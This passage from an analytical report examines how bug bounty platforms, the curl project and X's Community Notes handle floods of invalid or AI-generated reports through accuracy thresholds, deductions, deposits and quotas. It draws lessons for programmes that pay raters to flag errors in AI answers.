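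Bugcrowd uses this 50% standard, and any company that sets a minimum Signal of 1.0 effectively does too. Meeting it takes much more work for hunters whose first impressions are less accurate. A hunter whose first impressions are right 40% of the time has to validate a third of discoveries, while one whose impressions are right 10% of the time has to validate 89%. The second hunter might be careless or looking for a kind of vulnerability that is hard to recognise.

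In this calculation, hunters report every real bug they find, but the company still receives fewer valid reports. Each discovery now brings extra work, so hunters spend less time looking, and some stop altogether.

### Limiting reports or charging for bad ones

A report-rate threshold limits the total number of reports a hunter can send, whether or not they are valid. If the hunter with 100 discoveries may send only 40 reports, the best response is to validate 75 and report 40, the same as under the 50% accuracy threshold. A hunter with 30 discoveries never reaches the limit and can report all of them unchecked, including 24 false ones. A hunter with 300 discoveries has 60 real ones but can report at most 40. The cap therefore prevents the most productive hunter from reporting every real discovery, but does not reduce the least productive hunter's false reports.

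Laszka and colleagues propose a third policy, the validation reward. In the version they analyse, the company raises the bounty and deducts an amount for each invalid report. Despite its name, this policy works like the deductions for rejected flags described earlier and gives hunters the same reason to check their reports before submitting them.

The comparison of the policies uses made-up but plausible numbers. A valid report is worth 10 to the company, processing any report costs 1, an hour of a hunter's time is worth 1 and 20% of discoveries are real. With no policy against invalid reports, the company does best with a bounty of 2.07. The figures in the table assume that same bounty and hunters who validate quickly. The company's gains come directly from the paper, while the changes in reports and the size of the deduction are derived from the paper's functions.

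| Policy | Valid reports lost | Invalid reports avoided | Company's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy threshold of 74% | 24% | 93% | 70% |
| Cap of 0.2 reports per hunter | 34% | 99% | 55% |
| Deduction of 0.17 per invalid report | 29% | 100% | 69% |

The cap is hard to set well because the company's gain falls quickly if the cap is slightly too high or too low. A poorly chosen cap can leave the company worse off than having no policy. The other two policies perform well over a wider range of settings. A deduction of only about a twelfth of the bounty is enough to make these hunters validate everything.

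The company gains 70% in the example, but it loses nearly a quarter of the valid reports. The trade is worthwhile because a valid report is worth only ten times the cost of reading a report. At the same bounty, the 74% threshold would do more harm than good if a valid report were worth more than about 18 times that cost. That could easily be true for an organiser who uses raters to find dangerous medical errors. The threshold would also stop being worthwhile in the model if automation cut the cost of processing reports by more than about half. Lee writes that AI agents now handle close to half of HackerOne's reports by closing the clear-cut cases, and that a person reviews any closure the hunter comments on.

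Laszka and colleagues then add a second type of hunter, who makes the same discoveries but takes eight times as long to validate them. With the bounty at 2.07, any accuracy threshold above about 54% makes these slower hunters give up entirely, because validation takes them so long that taking part no longer pays.

When there are both types of hunter and the company can change the bounty, its best possible gain is 31% with an accuracy threshold, 13% with a cap and 52% with a deduction. The deduction does best because each hunter can decide how much checking is worthwhile. For example, the company gains 52% with a bounty of 4 and a deduction of 0.6. The quick hunters then validate everything, while the slow ones validate about a sixth of their discoveries and take the deduction for any mistakes in the rest. The company receives almost exactly as many valid reports as it did with no policy,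 and about two thirds fewer invalid ones. Much of the loss of valid reports in the table therefore occurs because the company adds a restriction without raising the bounty.

Laszka and colleagues chose the formulas behind these results without fitting them to hunters' behaviour, but they report that other reasonable numbers gave similar patterns. The comparison supports using a deduction where an organiser can collect one. In 2002, Schechter proposed charging a fee for each report, which would work even for newcomers, but Laszka and colleagues think it would keep many hunters away.

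### When hunters have to prove the vulnerability

The model's conclusion that hunters never validate depends on the assumption that reports take no effort, but writing one takes time, particularly if the company requires a demonstration. If a demonstration takes work worth *c*, checking first saves a hunter who would otherwise report everything an average of (1 − Φ)*c* per discovery, because false discoveries then need no demonstration. If 20% of discoveries are real and a demonstration takes $10 worth of work, the hunter gains from any check that takes less than $8 worth of work, even without a deduction or an accuracy threshold.

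Producing a working proof of concept often validates a report, because an attempt to exploit a false vulnerability will usually fail. GitHub's *Raising the bar* now requires a proof of concept that shows what an attacker could achieve, and says that a report is incomplete if it claims only that a flaw "could lead to" harm. It allows hunters to use AI tools but requires them to validate the output before submitting it.

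This only partly solves the problem, since people can still send reports without the required proof, and someone has to open each one to see what is missing. GitHub introduced the stricter rule after a sharp increase in reports that showed no real security impact, including some with no proof of concept. A false demonstration takes longer to dismiss than a missing one. Elastic, a software company whose programme used to receive 600 to 850 reports a year, says that analysts may have to set up an environment to test a claim. It says they spend most of their time on reports they close as informative or not applicable, and that with AI, producing a report now takes almost no effort. As *c* approaches zero, hunters again have little reason to check before they report.

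A failing test is the closest equivalent to a proof of concept when a rater flags an error in an AI answer. Deductions for wrong flags or a record of the rater's past flags matter more when the rater can allege an error, such as a missing caveat, without checking.

The model also leaves out honest mistakes by assuming that a hunter who validates a discovery is always right and that the company never rejects a valid report. If the adjudicator upholds only 80% of real vulnerabilities, even a careful hunter can't sustain an accuracy above 80%. To meet a 50% threshold, a hunter then has to validate 85% of discoveries rather than 75%. An organiser with unreliable adjudicators therefore needs a lower threshold than the model suggests.

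### Safe findings and spare accuracy

People who meet an accuracy threshold still have to keep their average above it. Suppose a rater's flags succeed 90% of the time on easy errors and 35% of the time on difficult ones. If a successful flag earns a $4 bonus, a failed one brings no deduction, and each takes 50 cents' worth of effort, a difficult flag nets 90 cents on average, so the rater would normally raise it.

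Under a 50% accuracy threshold, a difficult flag falls 15 percentage points short on average, while an easy one exceeds the threshold by 40. One easy flag makes up for more than two difficult ones, so a rater with a normal mix of work is unlikely to fall below the threshold. If the threshold is 74%, a difficult flag falls 39 points short and an easy one exceeds it by only 16, so the rater needs between two and three easy flags to make up for each difficult one. A rater who can't find enough easy errors has to leave difficult ones unreported, and one who can may look for trivial mistakes just to protect their record.

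Hunters who want to maintain their public Signal need a higher success rate as it rises. A hunter with a Signal of 1 can maintain it with reports that have a 50% chance of success, but for a hunter with a Signal of 5, any report with less than an 83% chance is likely to lower the average. The hunters with the best records, who may well be the most careful, therefore have the strongest reason to avoid reporting uncertain findings.

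HackerOne softens the effect by not penalizing reports closed as informative and by letting hunters withdraw a report without penalty before anyone rules on it. Rating schemes could easily allow withdrawals too, but raters might then submit everything and withdraw whatever looked weak, so adjudicators would need to wait before starting a review.

An accuracy threshold also lets people with good records be careless. A hunter with 40 valid reports out of 50 could submit 30 invalid ones before their accuracy fell to 50%. A deduction, by comparison, penalizes each bad report, including the first.

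Bans based on a simple count of invalid reports are harsher on people who submit more. Bugcrowd announced in 2026 that it would ban accounts for submitting ten or more invalid reports or for mass-producing submissions. Taken literally, the ten-report limit would ban someone after about 100 reports even if 90% of them were valid. It would be fairer to count invalid reports over a fixed period or to set the limit as a share of all reports.

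### What newcomers may do

Platforms disagree about how to treat new hunters, who have no record. HackerOne initially took a generous view. *Introducing Reputation* attributed most of the noise to a minority of people who sent reports they had little confidence in, but noted that many of them learned from each failure. GitHub, which began requiring a minimum Signal in July 2026, said newcomers could make up to four initial submissions, which it considered enough for someone with a genuine finding. HackerOne's current documentation allows three.

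If 25% of a newcomer's reports are valid, about the average for HackerOne, there is a 42% chance that all three trial reports fail and the newcomer must wait 90 days. If 60% are valid, the chance is 6%. Both figures ignore any refills for duplicates. The trial separates strong newcomers from average ones fairly well, but it also shuts out many people who are no worse than the typical hunter. They can still start with programmes that have no minimum.

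Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) set the minimum Signal at 1.0 after the open-source project's volunteers received more than 30 reports in a month, more than they could handle. The project at first let newcomers submit as usual, but from 19 February 2026 hunters without a Signal could no longer report to Node.js through HackerOne and had to contact its security team through a chat service. A newcomer can still report a serious finding this way, but has to know whom to ask and gets no trial report to start a record. The maintainers of curl, another open-source project, had also complained of low-quality AI-written reports.

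Under Bugcrowd's *Submission Limit*, a new account can have only one report awaiting review at a time and can send at most six a week. The limits last for at least a week and end once the hunter's accuracy is above 50%. Waiting for each ruling gives newcomers a chance to learn from a rejection before they repeat the mistake, and it prevents them from sending many bad reports at once. But if reviews are slow, a newcomer may be unable to report an urgent problem while an earlier report is in the queue.

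Bugcrowd also limits established hunters to six reports a week, for at least seven days, if their accuracy over the past 90 days is below 50%. It applies this test to hunters who have made ten submissions in that time, and uses the 90-day figure if at least five have reached a final result. Luck has a large effect on accuracy scores based on so few reports. A hunter whose reports succeed 60% of the time has a 32% chance of scoring below 50% on five decided reports, a 17% chance on ten and about a 6% chance on fifty. Such weak evidence justifies a temporary limit but not permanent exclusion.

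Any limit of this kind fails if people can open new accounts. Bugcrowd found hunters using several accounts to avoid sanctions and spread out their submissions, and now requires proof of identity before anyone can report to its managed bounty programmes. HackerOne has introduced a similar requirement. Organisers who hire raters through a contract already know the raters' identities, but those who recruit anonymous crowd workers may face the same problem.

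Platforms can also reward hunters with good records without barring anyone else. GitHub's new invitation-only tier pays three to four times as much as its public programme for a vulnerability of the same severity. Hunters qualify with one critical finding, two high-severity ones, four medium ones or seven low ones. Failed reports don't count against them here, so they can attempt difficult work without endangering their place. But seven low-severity findings may be the easiest way to qualify, which gives newcomers some reason to start with safe ones. Bugcrowd describes letting hunters with very high accuracy skip ahead in the review queue. Newcomers can still report, although they may wait longer for a decision.

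A bug bounty hunter who loses the right to report leaves the programme without affecting the software's approval, but a rater who can no longer flag errors and keeps working will approve every answer, including the ones they know to be wrong. On the five-rater panel in the earlier example, taking away one rater's flagging rights lowers the chance of catching a subtle error from 67% to 59%, while the records still show five people checking each answer. The organiser should replace that rater on the panel, or at least stop counting their approvals. New raters can practise on answers with known errors before they join, as the students working for Wen and colleagues did, so that their first mistakes don't go on their record.

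## The curl project's removal of its bug bounty

The curl project received worthless reports despite HackerOne's points and limits. Curl is a free program and software library for transferring data over the internet, and it runs on phones, cars, televisions and servers. A seven-person security team judges each vulnerability report. In January 2026 Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and leader, announced that the project would stop paying for reports.

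### Six years of paid reports

The project began paying bug hunters through HackerOne in April 2019. It paid roughly $500 for a low-severity vulnerability, $2,500 for a medium one and almost $5,000 for a high one. In *curl bug-bounty stats*, Stenberg counted 477 reports over the first five and a half years. The team confirmed 15.4% as vulnerabilities, while another 19.4% were ordinary bugs and 65.3% were neither. Stenberg still called the bounty a clear success, because the team could dismiss most of the bad reports within a few minutes.

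By the time the bounty closed, it had produced 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost over $100,000. The share of reports that the team confirmed had been above 15% in earlier years, but it fell below 5% in 2025 because hunters sent many more reports that were wrong. Valid reports kept arriving at about the same rate as before, nearly one a month, and the total rose from 73 in about October 2024 to 87 in January 2026.

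According to Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), as of July 2025 about 20% of that year's submissions to curl's bug bounty were "AI slop", his term for worthless AI-written reports, and about 5% were genuine vulnerabilities. Stenberg suspected that AI had also misled many of the people who submitted the other three quarters, but he wondered too whether bounty hunters had already found the easy vulnerabilities.

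The curl team received twelve reports on HackerOne in one week of December 2025 and confirmed none of them. In January, it received seven within sixteen hours. Some described real bugs, which took a good while to deal with, but none described a vulnerability.

Curl's report volume rose in 2025, but HackerOne found that volume stayed flat or fell slightly at similar open-source programmes that also paid for reports, including Ruby, Node.js and Rails. Because all these projects offered rewards, money alone can't explain why curl fared worse, though Stenberg suspected it was a large part of curl's problem. Timing may explain some of the difference, since Node.js was also struggling with its reports by early 2026.

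### What each report cost the team

Three or four members of the team checked each report in 2025, often spending half an hour each and sometimes as long as three hours. Each report therefore took 1.5 to 12 person-hours. Even at 1.5 person-hours per report, the team spends 10 person-hours on checking for each confirmed vulnerability if 15% of reports are valid, and 30 if 5% are.

Stenberg works on curl full-time, but he wrote that his colleagues might have only three hours a week for it. Eight bad reports arrived in one week that July. If each report took half an hour from each person involved, the eight would have taken the average team member about two hours.

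Well-written false reports take the longest to dismiss. In December 2023 someone reported a buffer overflow, a flaw in which a program writes more data to a block of memory than it can hold. The report was neat and detailed and proposed a fix, and its author had a decent reputation on HackerOne. Stenberg read the code three times in nineteen minutes without finding the flaw. He then questioned the author repeatedly, got more invented details in reply, and closed the report that afternoon.

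The rewards cost curl nothing in the later years because a sponsor, the Internet Bug Bounty, paid them. The sponsor also gave curl 20% of the money it spent on each bounty. By ending the program, the team gave up this small income in the hope of saving time.

Checking claims can cost far more than producing them. In a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg quoted an estimate by Contrast Security, a software security company, for an AI scan of one large business application. The scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, or 9 cents per finding. Checking them all, at half an hour of an engineer's time each, would cost about $128,000, or $36 per finding.

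### Bans and ridicule

curl stopped paying rewards on 31 January 2026 and asked people to report through GitHub instead. According to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* (2026), curl explained in its new policy that a bounty gives people too much incentive to invent problems. The maintainers continued to penalize people who submitted AI slop by banning them and ridiculing them in public.

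ITPro (2026) reports that one person Stenberg had ridiculed said the ridicule had ruined their professional life. After a long discussion with them, Stenberg wrote that such bug reporters are often ordinary people misled by AI, and that they might learn from the experience. He still defended ridicule as one of the better ways to teach people not to report anything they don't understand and can't reproduce.

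Ridicule penalises reporters much as a deduction would, but the organiser doesn't need to hold any of their money. However, nobody can set the size of the penalty in advance, and it hurts people who report under their own names far more than those with disposable accounts. Bans have the same uneven effect, and Stenberg had already called them toothless. An organiser who employs raters can respond more gently, for example by explaining privately why a flag failed.

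### What happened after the money went

Stenberg wrote that the inflow of reports had "dried out substantially" after the bounty ended. GitHub was poorly suited to handling them because the team couldn't publish invalid reports marked as such, label reports for later statistics or add comments that only team members could see. On 1 March curl went back to HackerOne, still without rewards.

The reports then returned in greater numbers and with better quality. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April the volume was about double the 2025 rate, the slop had gone, and the team was confirming 15–16% of reports as vulnerabilities. In May, more than one report arrived per day, according to *The pressure* (2026).

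| Period | Reward | Reports | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | Yes | About 7 a month | 15.4% | 19.4% |
| First half of 2025 | Yes | About 2 a week | About 5% | – |
| From March 2026 | No | More than 1 a day by May | 15–16% in April | About 43% over the year |

At these rates, curl was receiving four or five valid reports a month, compared with about one a month while it paid bounties. In June Stenberg projected that curl would publish more than 70 vulnerabilities in 2026. Some of them came from AI scans that the project itself ran or requested, so the projection overstates what outside reporters found.

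The better reports increased the team's workload. Maintainers can dismiss nonsense quickly, but they have to understand a plausible report, and a valid one also needs a fix and a public advisory. In his October talk, Stenberg said each issue took hours to days. The maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026 so that they could rest and catch up on other work, and Stenberg called the pause possibly their best decision in a long while.

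In October the team moved reports of low or medium severity from HackerOne to curl's public issue list, where anyone can help assess them. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) attributes the move entirely to the number of reports. Stenberg acknowledged that the change gives attackers a little more time to exploit a flaw before users get the fix, which is why serious reports stay private.

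The team has also become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. In November Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that curl had asked to join, sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg reported in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) that the team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that three were not bugs. The remaining claim had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

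The share of reports confirmed, 11%, was below the year's average, but Stenberg noted that the team had raised its requirements for low-severity vulnerabilities. An overloaded adjudicator has good reason to do this, but if curl had charged people for rejected reports, reporters would have lost money because the standard had changed, even if their work was as good as before.

### Money, channel or better tools

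Between January and April 2026, the curl project stopped paying for bug reports, moved its reporting to GitHub and back, and began getting reports from people with better AI tools. Any of these changes could have affected the reports it received.

The lull in February could mean that people had been reporting for money or that they hadn't yet found the new address. Stenberg considered both explanations. When curl reopened the old channel in March, many reports came in even though there was still no reward, so money can't have been the main reason for them. The bounty may still have attracted the people who sent slop in 2025, and some of them might have returned if curl had restored it.

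Stenberg credits the tools for the improvement. He told Elektroniktidningen that HackerOne had done "basically nothing new that could explain this", and that many projects not on HackerOne had seen the same change. Maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js agreed with him. In an informal poll, people from more than 25 projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him of a similar trend. These projects did not all end a bounty that winter, so a shared cause is more likely than curl's removal of its bounty. The poll was not representative, since he lists only projects that confirmed the trend.

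Some programmes that kept paying bounties have fared worse. The Zcash Community Grants committee, which funds work on the Zcash cryptocurrency, closed its bounty in 2026, citing curl's experience. The committee said the programme had helped to resolve important issues but was attracting more duplicate and speculative reports. Sophos, a security company that still pays bounties, says in *bug bounties in the mythos era* that AI has dramatically worsened an already low ratio of valid to invalid reports. Perhaps better tools improved the best reports everywhere, while bounties continued to attract speculative ones. But these programmes cover different software and may judge reports differently, so they are only loosely comparable with curl.

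February was the only month after the bounty ended in which reports had not yet visibly improved, and curl was also using a different reporting channel that month. The sequence therefore can't show how many worthless reports the bounty had caused or how many valid ones curl lost by ending it. The first 69 rewards had gone to 27 people, and one, Harry Sintonen, had earned 25, so losing a few skilled hunters could matter a great deal. The sequence does show that a prominent project can receive plenty of valid reports without paying for them when capable AI tools are widely available.

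Someone who manages raters can run a much cleaner test by randomly choosing which batches of answers carry a bonus. The difference in valid and false flags between batches with and without the bonus will show its effect, even if the raters' tools improve during the test.

### Charging people to report

Schechter proposed in 2002 that testers pay the cost of processing their reports. The curl project's minimum of 1.5 person-hours per report would cost $45 at $30 an hour, the adjudicator's wage in the earlier examples.

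Stenberg considered charging people to submit reports but decided against it. Collecting money from people in many countries is complicated, and refunds and disputed payments add work. A fee would also keep out some people with genuine findings. He had earlier called the idea rather hostile for a project that wants to be as open as possible. Dropping the reward seemed simpler to him, though he did not rule out a fee later.

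*Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*, by Cohen, argues for a refundable charge of around $100. His company had spent a lot of engineering time on false AI-written reports. He writes that reports with a 1% chance of success used to be rare, because working out a possible attack took much more effort than checking it. Working one out now takes very little effort, and almost all the burden of a wrong report falls on the organisation offering the reward. Cohen would refund anyone who made an earnest attempt, even if they were mistaken.

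Under the formula, the threshold depends heavily on who gets the refund. This example uses curl's average reward of about $1,220 and assumes that writing a report with AI takes $5 worth of time.

| Charge | Lowest chance of success at which reporting pays | Charge paid on a successful report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | $0 |
| $100 fee, never refunded | 8.6% | $100 |
| $100 deposit, lost on every rejected report | 8.0% | $0 |
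| $100 deposit, lost on one rejected report in five | 2.0% | $0 |

A fee and a strict deposit are about equally effective at discouraging reports that are unlikely to be accepted. A generous refund policy protects people who make honest mistakes, but it removes most of the deterrent because people who are fairly sure of a refund will still send reports with a slim chance of acceptance. The deterrent survives only if the adjudicator can tell careless reports from earnest ones.

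None of this works well once a project stops paying rewards, because a volunteer would be risking $100 just to help the maintainers.

Cohen also warns that dishonest organisers could set up fake programmes, collect the charges and never pay a reward. Even an honest organiser would gain a little from each rejection. One reader of his post suggested giving forfeited deposits to charity. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, instead requires people who report to its bounty to first "burn" a small amount of cryptocurrency by sending it where nobody can spend it. The foundation therefore gains nothing by rejecting a report.

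Several programmes now use charges of this kind:

- Cantina's *Deposits for Bounty Submissions* describes a platform where the organiser of a bounty can require a deposit, with $100 as the example. People lose it for spam, for low-effort or AI-generated reports, and for deliberately exaggerating how serious a flaw is. They keep it if an ordinary report fails.
- Sherlock, a security company for blockchain projects, requires a deposit with every report and says that this filters out speculative and duplicate ones. Under its platform rules, nobody gets the deposit back for a flaw that was already public. An organiser who calls a report a duplicate must have clear evidence of where the flaw had appeared.
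- The Ethereum Foundation never refunds the burn, and it discards any report that lacks a proof of concept.

There is little evidence of how these charges affected the number of reports. Cantina and Sherlock give no figures for reports before and after they introduced deposits. The Ethereum Foundation's form warns that replies will probably take several days because of a large increase in reports, so its burn has not kept the queue short. The burn may have slowed the increase, or the foundation may have introduced it in response. When rewards reach $1,000,000, a small charge barely changes how likely a report must be to succeed before it is worth submitting. Even with a $10,000 reward, a hypothetical $10 burn would deter only reports with less than a 0.1% chance of earning the reward. A small charge probably does more to stop people from submitting thousands of reports automatically.

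Sponsors rarely need to charge raters up front, because they can deduct money from the raters' pay. A deposit might suit an open scheme such as MiroMind's, which pays strangers $100 for each error they report.

### Demonstrations that someone can run

In his October talk, Stenberg analyzed a false report that attributed a flaw to a function that doesn't exist in curl. The report included a session from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program. The session, the crash and the memory contents it displayed were all invented. The report had everything a careful reader would look for, and the only way to expose it was to compare it with the real program. AI had made such evidence easy to fake without making it any quicker to check.

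Code contributions never caused curl the same trouble as vulnerability reports, although other projects complained of AI slop in code too. About 200 automated jobs build and test each proposed change to curl before a maintainer looks at it, so code that fails wastes only computer time. Vulnerability reports had no such filter because they were written in prose.

For most flaws in its network software, the Ethereum Foundation requires the reporter to supply either an attack that runs on a small private copy of the network or a test in a standard format that others can repeat. A test of a single component is not enough, because other parts of the system might block the attack in practice. The attack also cannot start from a situation that could never arise. These rules address a problem that one reader of Cohen's post had seen in a security competition, where chatbots produced "simulations"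 of an attack that did not involve the real software and were hard to refute.

A working demonstration can also help reviewers judge a report correctly in less time. In September 2026, Luna Tong, an Anthropic employee, reported one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in years and included a complete environment in which anyone could reproduce it. The curl team confirmed the vulnerability within hours.

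Honest reporters also benefit now that demonstrating a problem takes little effort. Building a reproducer, a script that triggers the problem, used to be a difficult part of a bug hunter's work, and it now takes "just a prompt or two", Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026). But a reproducer shows only how the program behaves, and someone still has to decide whether that behaviour is a vulnerability. When Anthropic's Mythos model scanned curl in May 2026, it listed five vulnerabilities as confirmed. The curl team spent hours on them and accepted one. Of the other four, one was an ordinary bug and three concerned behaviour that curl's documentation already describes.

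For AI outputs, an organiser could automate the first half of this work. If a rater claims that generated code is faulty, the adjudicator's system should run the failing test and ignore any pasted results. If a rater cites a source, software can check that the source exists and contains the quoted passage. A person then only has to decide whether the test asks for something the task required, or whether the passage contradicts the answer. Raters who prove a trivial defect but call it serious will still get through the automatic check, much as 36 ordinary bugs did in the scanner's list.

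### Volunteers and hired raters

People who report flaws in curl choose to look for them, and they have reasons besides money. A confirmed vulnerability brings public credit, and AI companies can use one to show what their tools can do. Hired raters who check routine answers all day get neither benefit. The fact that valid reports kept coming after curl ended its rewards is therefore little reason to expect raters who lose a bonus to keep flagging real errors.

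Curl also has less control than a rating project over how many claims it receives. Anyone can send a report to curl, and two people with the same AI tool may send the same one within days. An organiser who assigns 1,000 answers to each of five raters knows they will return at most 5,000 verdicts, and can hire enough adjudicators to handle them.

The maintainers could also stop accepting reports for a month. An organiser who gave tired adjudicators the same break while raters kept working would have to withhold that month's AI answers, because unflagged answers count as approved.

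## Loss of flagging rights on Community Notes and Stack Exchange

Community Notes is a feature of the social network X, formerly Twitter, that lets volunteers attach short corrections, called notes, to misleading posts. X does not pay these volunteers, called contributors, so it cannot penalize them by deducting pay. Instead, it makes them earn the right to write notes, limits how many they can write in a day, and suspends the right if their notes do badly.

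A note resembles a flag with a demonstration, because the writer claims that a post is misleading and explains why, usually with a link to a source. Other contributors adjudicate by rating the note. If the ratings are good enough, X labels the note "Helpful" and displays it under the post. Other notes are labeled "Not Helpful" or remain undecided as "Needs More Ratings".

### How X scores a note

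A simple majority isn't enough. According to X's *Introduction*, a note needs agreement between contributors who have sometimes disagreed in their past ratings. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, give the core of the method. The algorithm models each rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, as

rating = μ + *h* + *i* + *f* × *g*,

where μ is the general average, *h* is the rater's generosity, *i* is the note's helpfulness regardless of viewpoint, and *f* × *g* measures how well the rater's viewpoint matches the note's slant. The algorithm infers viewpoints from patterns in past ratings. A note becomes Helpful if *i* reaches 0.4 and Not Helpful if *i* falls below −0.05.

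Suppose 90 contributors from one side rate a note 0.8 on average, and 10 from the other side rate it 0.2. The plain average is 0.74. The algorithm attributes the gap to viewpoint and scores the note at about 0.5, as a rater midway between the sides would. A note that averages 0.7 on both sides therefore scores higher, despite its lower plain average.

### Earning and losing the right to write

New Community Notes contributors can rate notes but not write them. They start with a Rating Impact of zero and can write once it reaches five, as Twitter announced in 2022. The score rises when a contributor rates a note before it has a status and the rating matches the eventual status, and falls when the two don't match. According to Alimohammadi and colleagues, writers lose the right to submit notes if at least three of their latest five have received a Not Helpful status.

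Writers can also lose influence as raters of other people's notes. X's *Contributor helpfulness scores* describes a test that takes the share of a writer's notes that became Helpful and subtracts five times the share that became Not Helpful. If the result is negative, the writer's ratings no longer count in the second round of scoring. Deleting a bad note doesn't remove it from this calculation.

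### The daily limit for human writers

X originally let successful writers write almost as many notes as they liked. In a January 2024 note in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024), a contributor gave the daily limit as Writing Impact plus five and calculated that one prolific account could write 257 notes a day. According to another note, from April, X had begun to consider a writer's hit rate too.

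The combined rule appears in Meltwater's *What Are X / Twitter Community Notes And How Do They Fight Disinformation?* (2024). Writers with a negative Writing Impact can write one note a day. Everyone else apparently gets the lower of two numbers:

- Writing Impact + 5
- hit rate × 200

Writing Impact is in effect the number of Helpful notes minus the number of Not Helpful ones, and the hit rate is that figure divided by the total number of notes the person has written. The table applies the rule to four writers with 100 notes each. The average writer's results are close to those in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an analysis of public data from September 2025 to March 2026 by the R Street Institute, a think tank.

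| Writer | Helpful | Not Helpful | Undecided | Impact + 5 | Hit rate × 200 | Notes a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 30 | 2 | 68 | 33 | 56 | 33 |
| Average | 9 | 4 | 87 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Weak | 5 | 4 | 91 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Negative record | 3 | 5 | 92 | – | – | 1 |

The hit rate always sets the limit for anyone who has written 200 notes or more. The prolific account's limit would fall from 257 to 20 notes a day if its hit rate were 10%. The rule as written would also allow no notes to a beginner whose first notes are all undecided, so X presumably applies a minimum.

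The limit mainly restricts writers with poor records and the few who are very active. R Street Institute found only one human account that wrote more than 1,000 notes in the seven months, or about five a day.

### Stricter terms for AI writers

Since September 2025, X has also let developers run AI systems that write notes, which human contributors then rate. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the rules in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They work on Community Notes, so this is X's own account.

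An AI writer first submits 50 trial notes for automated checks. At least 95% must have working links, and at least 98% must pass a filter for harassment and abuse. A model also predicts whether contributors will find each note helpful. At least 30% of the notes must score above the 20th percentile of past Helpful notes, and no more than 30% may score below the 5th percentile.

Of 65 accounts that began this process, 13 never submitted 50 notes. Of the 52 that did, five failed the third check, 15 passed but never published a note for rating, and 32 passed and published. The test therefore excluded few accounts, and most of the control comes from the quota applied afterwards.

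The quota depends on the hit rate over the past 14 days:

hit rate = (Helpful − Not Helpful) / (Helpful + Not Helpful + undecided).

A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500, though X's developer documentation gives a lower cap of 250 submissions a day. Undecided notes count only if they have at least ten ratings, because a note with fewer effectively can't become Helpful.

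That exclusion can raise an AI writer's daily limit tenfold. Suppose a writer has 200 recent notes, of which 24 are Helpful, 4 are Not Helpful and 172 are undecided. If 100 of the undecided notes have fewer than ten ratings, the hit rate is (24 − 4)/100, or 20%, and the writer can submit 500 notes a day. If every undecided note counted, the hit rate would be 10% and the limit 50.

A weaker AI writer with 10 Helpful and 6 Not Helpful notes out of 100 would have a hit rate of 4%. X requires a hit rate of at least 5% for anything beyond the smallest selection of posts, so this writer would lose access to most of the posts that X offers AI writers.

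### How many notes reach a verdict

Most notes never reach a verdict. Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025), in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, found that 87.1% of notes written since January 2024 were undecided and 9.4% were Helpful. R Street Institute's figures separate human and AI writers:

| | Human notes | AI notes |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 8.9% | 18.0% |
| Not Helpful | 4.1% | 2.3% |
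| Undecided | 79.5% | 71.5% |
| No status yet | 7.4% | 8.2% |
| Ratings used per Helpful note | 908 | 304 |

If a rating takes 1.5 minutes, as the R Street Institute assumes, each Helpful note by a human writer uses about 23 hours of other contributors' time, including time spent rating notes that don't succeed. An organiser who had to pay these contributors could not afford that much time for routine AI answers.

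*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) follows 43,782 notes that X displayed between November 2022 and July 2024, and reports that 30.2% later lost their Helpful status. A scheme that paid a bonus as soon as adjudicators agreed would have paid for the notes that later lost that status.

### How writers respond when a note fails

The share of note writers still active six months after their first note fell from 63% in early 2023 to 44% in late 2024, according to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025). The share of notes rated Helpful also fell, from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025. Writers whose notes never appear are less likely to continue, but they may also have been less committed or skilled to begin with.

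Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues tried to separate these explanations. They compared first-time writers whose notes scored just above the 0.4 cut-off for publication with those who scored just below it, reasoning that luck decides such close cases. About 69% of the writers just below the cut-off wrote another note. Having a first note published raised this by an estimated 9.6 percentage points, but the data are compatible with anything from a 3-point fall to a 24-point rise. Most writers below the cut-off had undecided notes, so the comparison gives little evidence about people whose notes were judged Not Helpful.

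Some contributors have other motives. When a fault in May 2025 briefly stopped X from displaying any notes, the number of contributors fell only to 57% of its usual level, even though nobody outside the programme could see their work.

### Whether the limits improved the notes

In December 2022, X extended the Rating Impact requirement to existing contributors. It explained that requiring new contributors to earn the right to write notes had greatly increased average note quality, as quoted in BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive*. The announcement gives no figures, and any increase could have come from admitting different people rather than from better work by the same people.

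The later fall in the share of Helpful notes doesn't prove X wrong, because that share also depends on how many contributors are available to rate. Data on the AI writers are somewhat better evidence. R Street Institute calculated each writer's success rate, meaning the share of its notes that became Helpful among those that reached a verdict. The seven most active AI writers, with over 2,000 notes each, all had success rates above 86%. Two accounts with rates below 50% wrote only 101 and 217 notes. A quota tied to hit rate should produce this pattern, although developers may also have given up on their weaker systems.

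Alimohammadi and colleagues think the scores changed behaviour for the worse. A contributor who believes a note is correct may still be 70% confident that it will end up Not Helpful. If matching the result earned a point and missing it lost one, an honest rating would lose 0.4 points on average and a dishonest one would gain 0.4.

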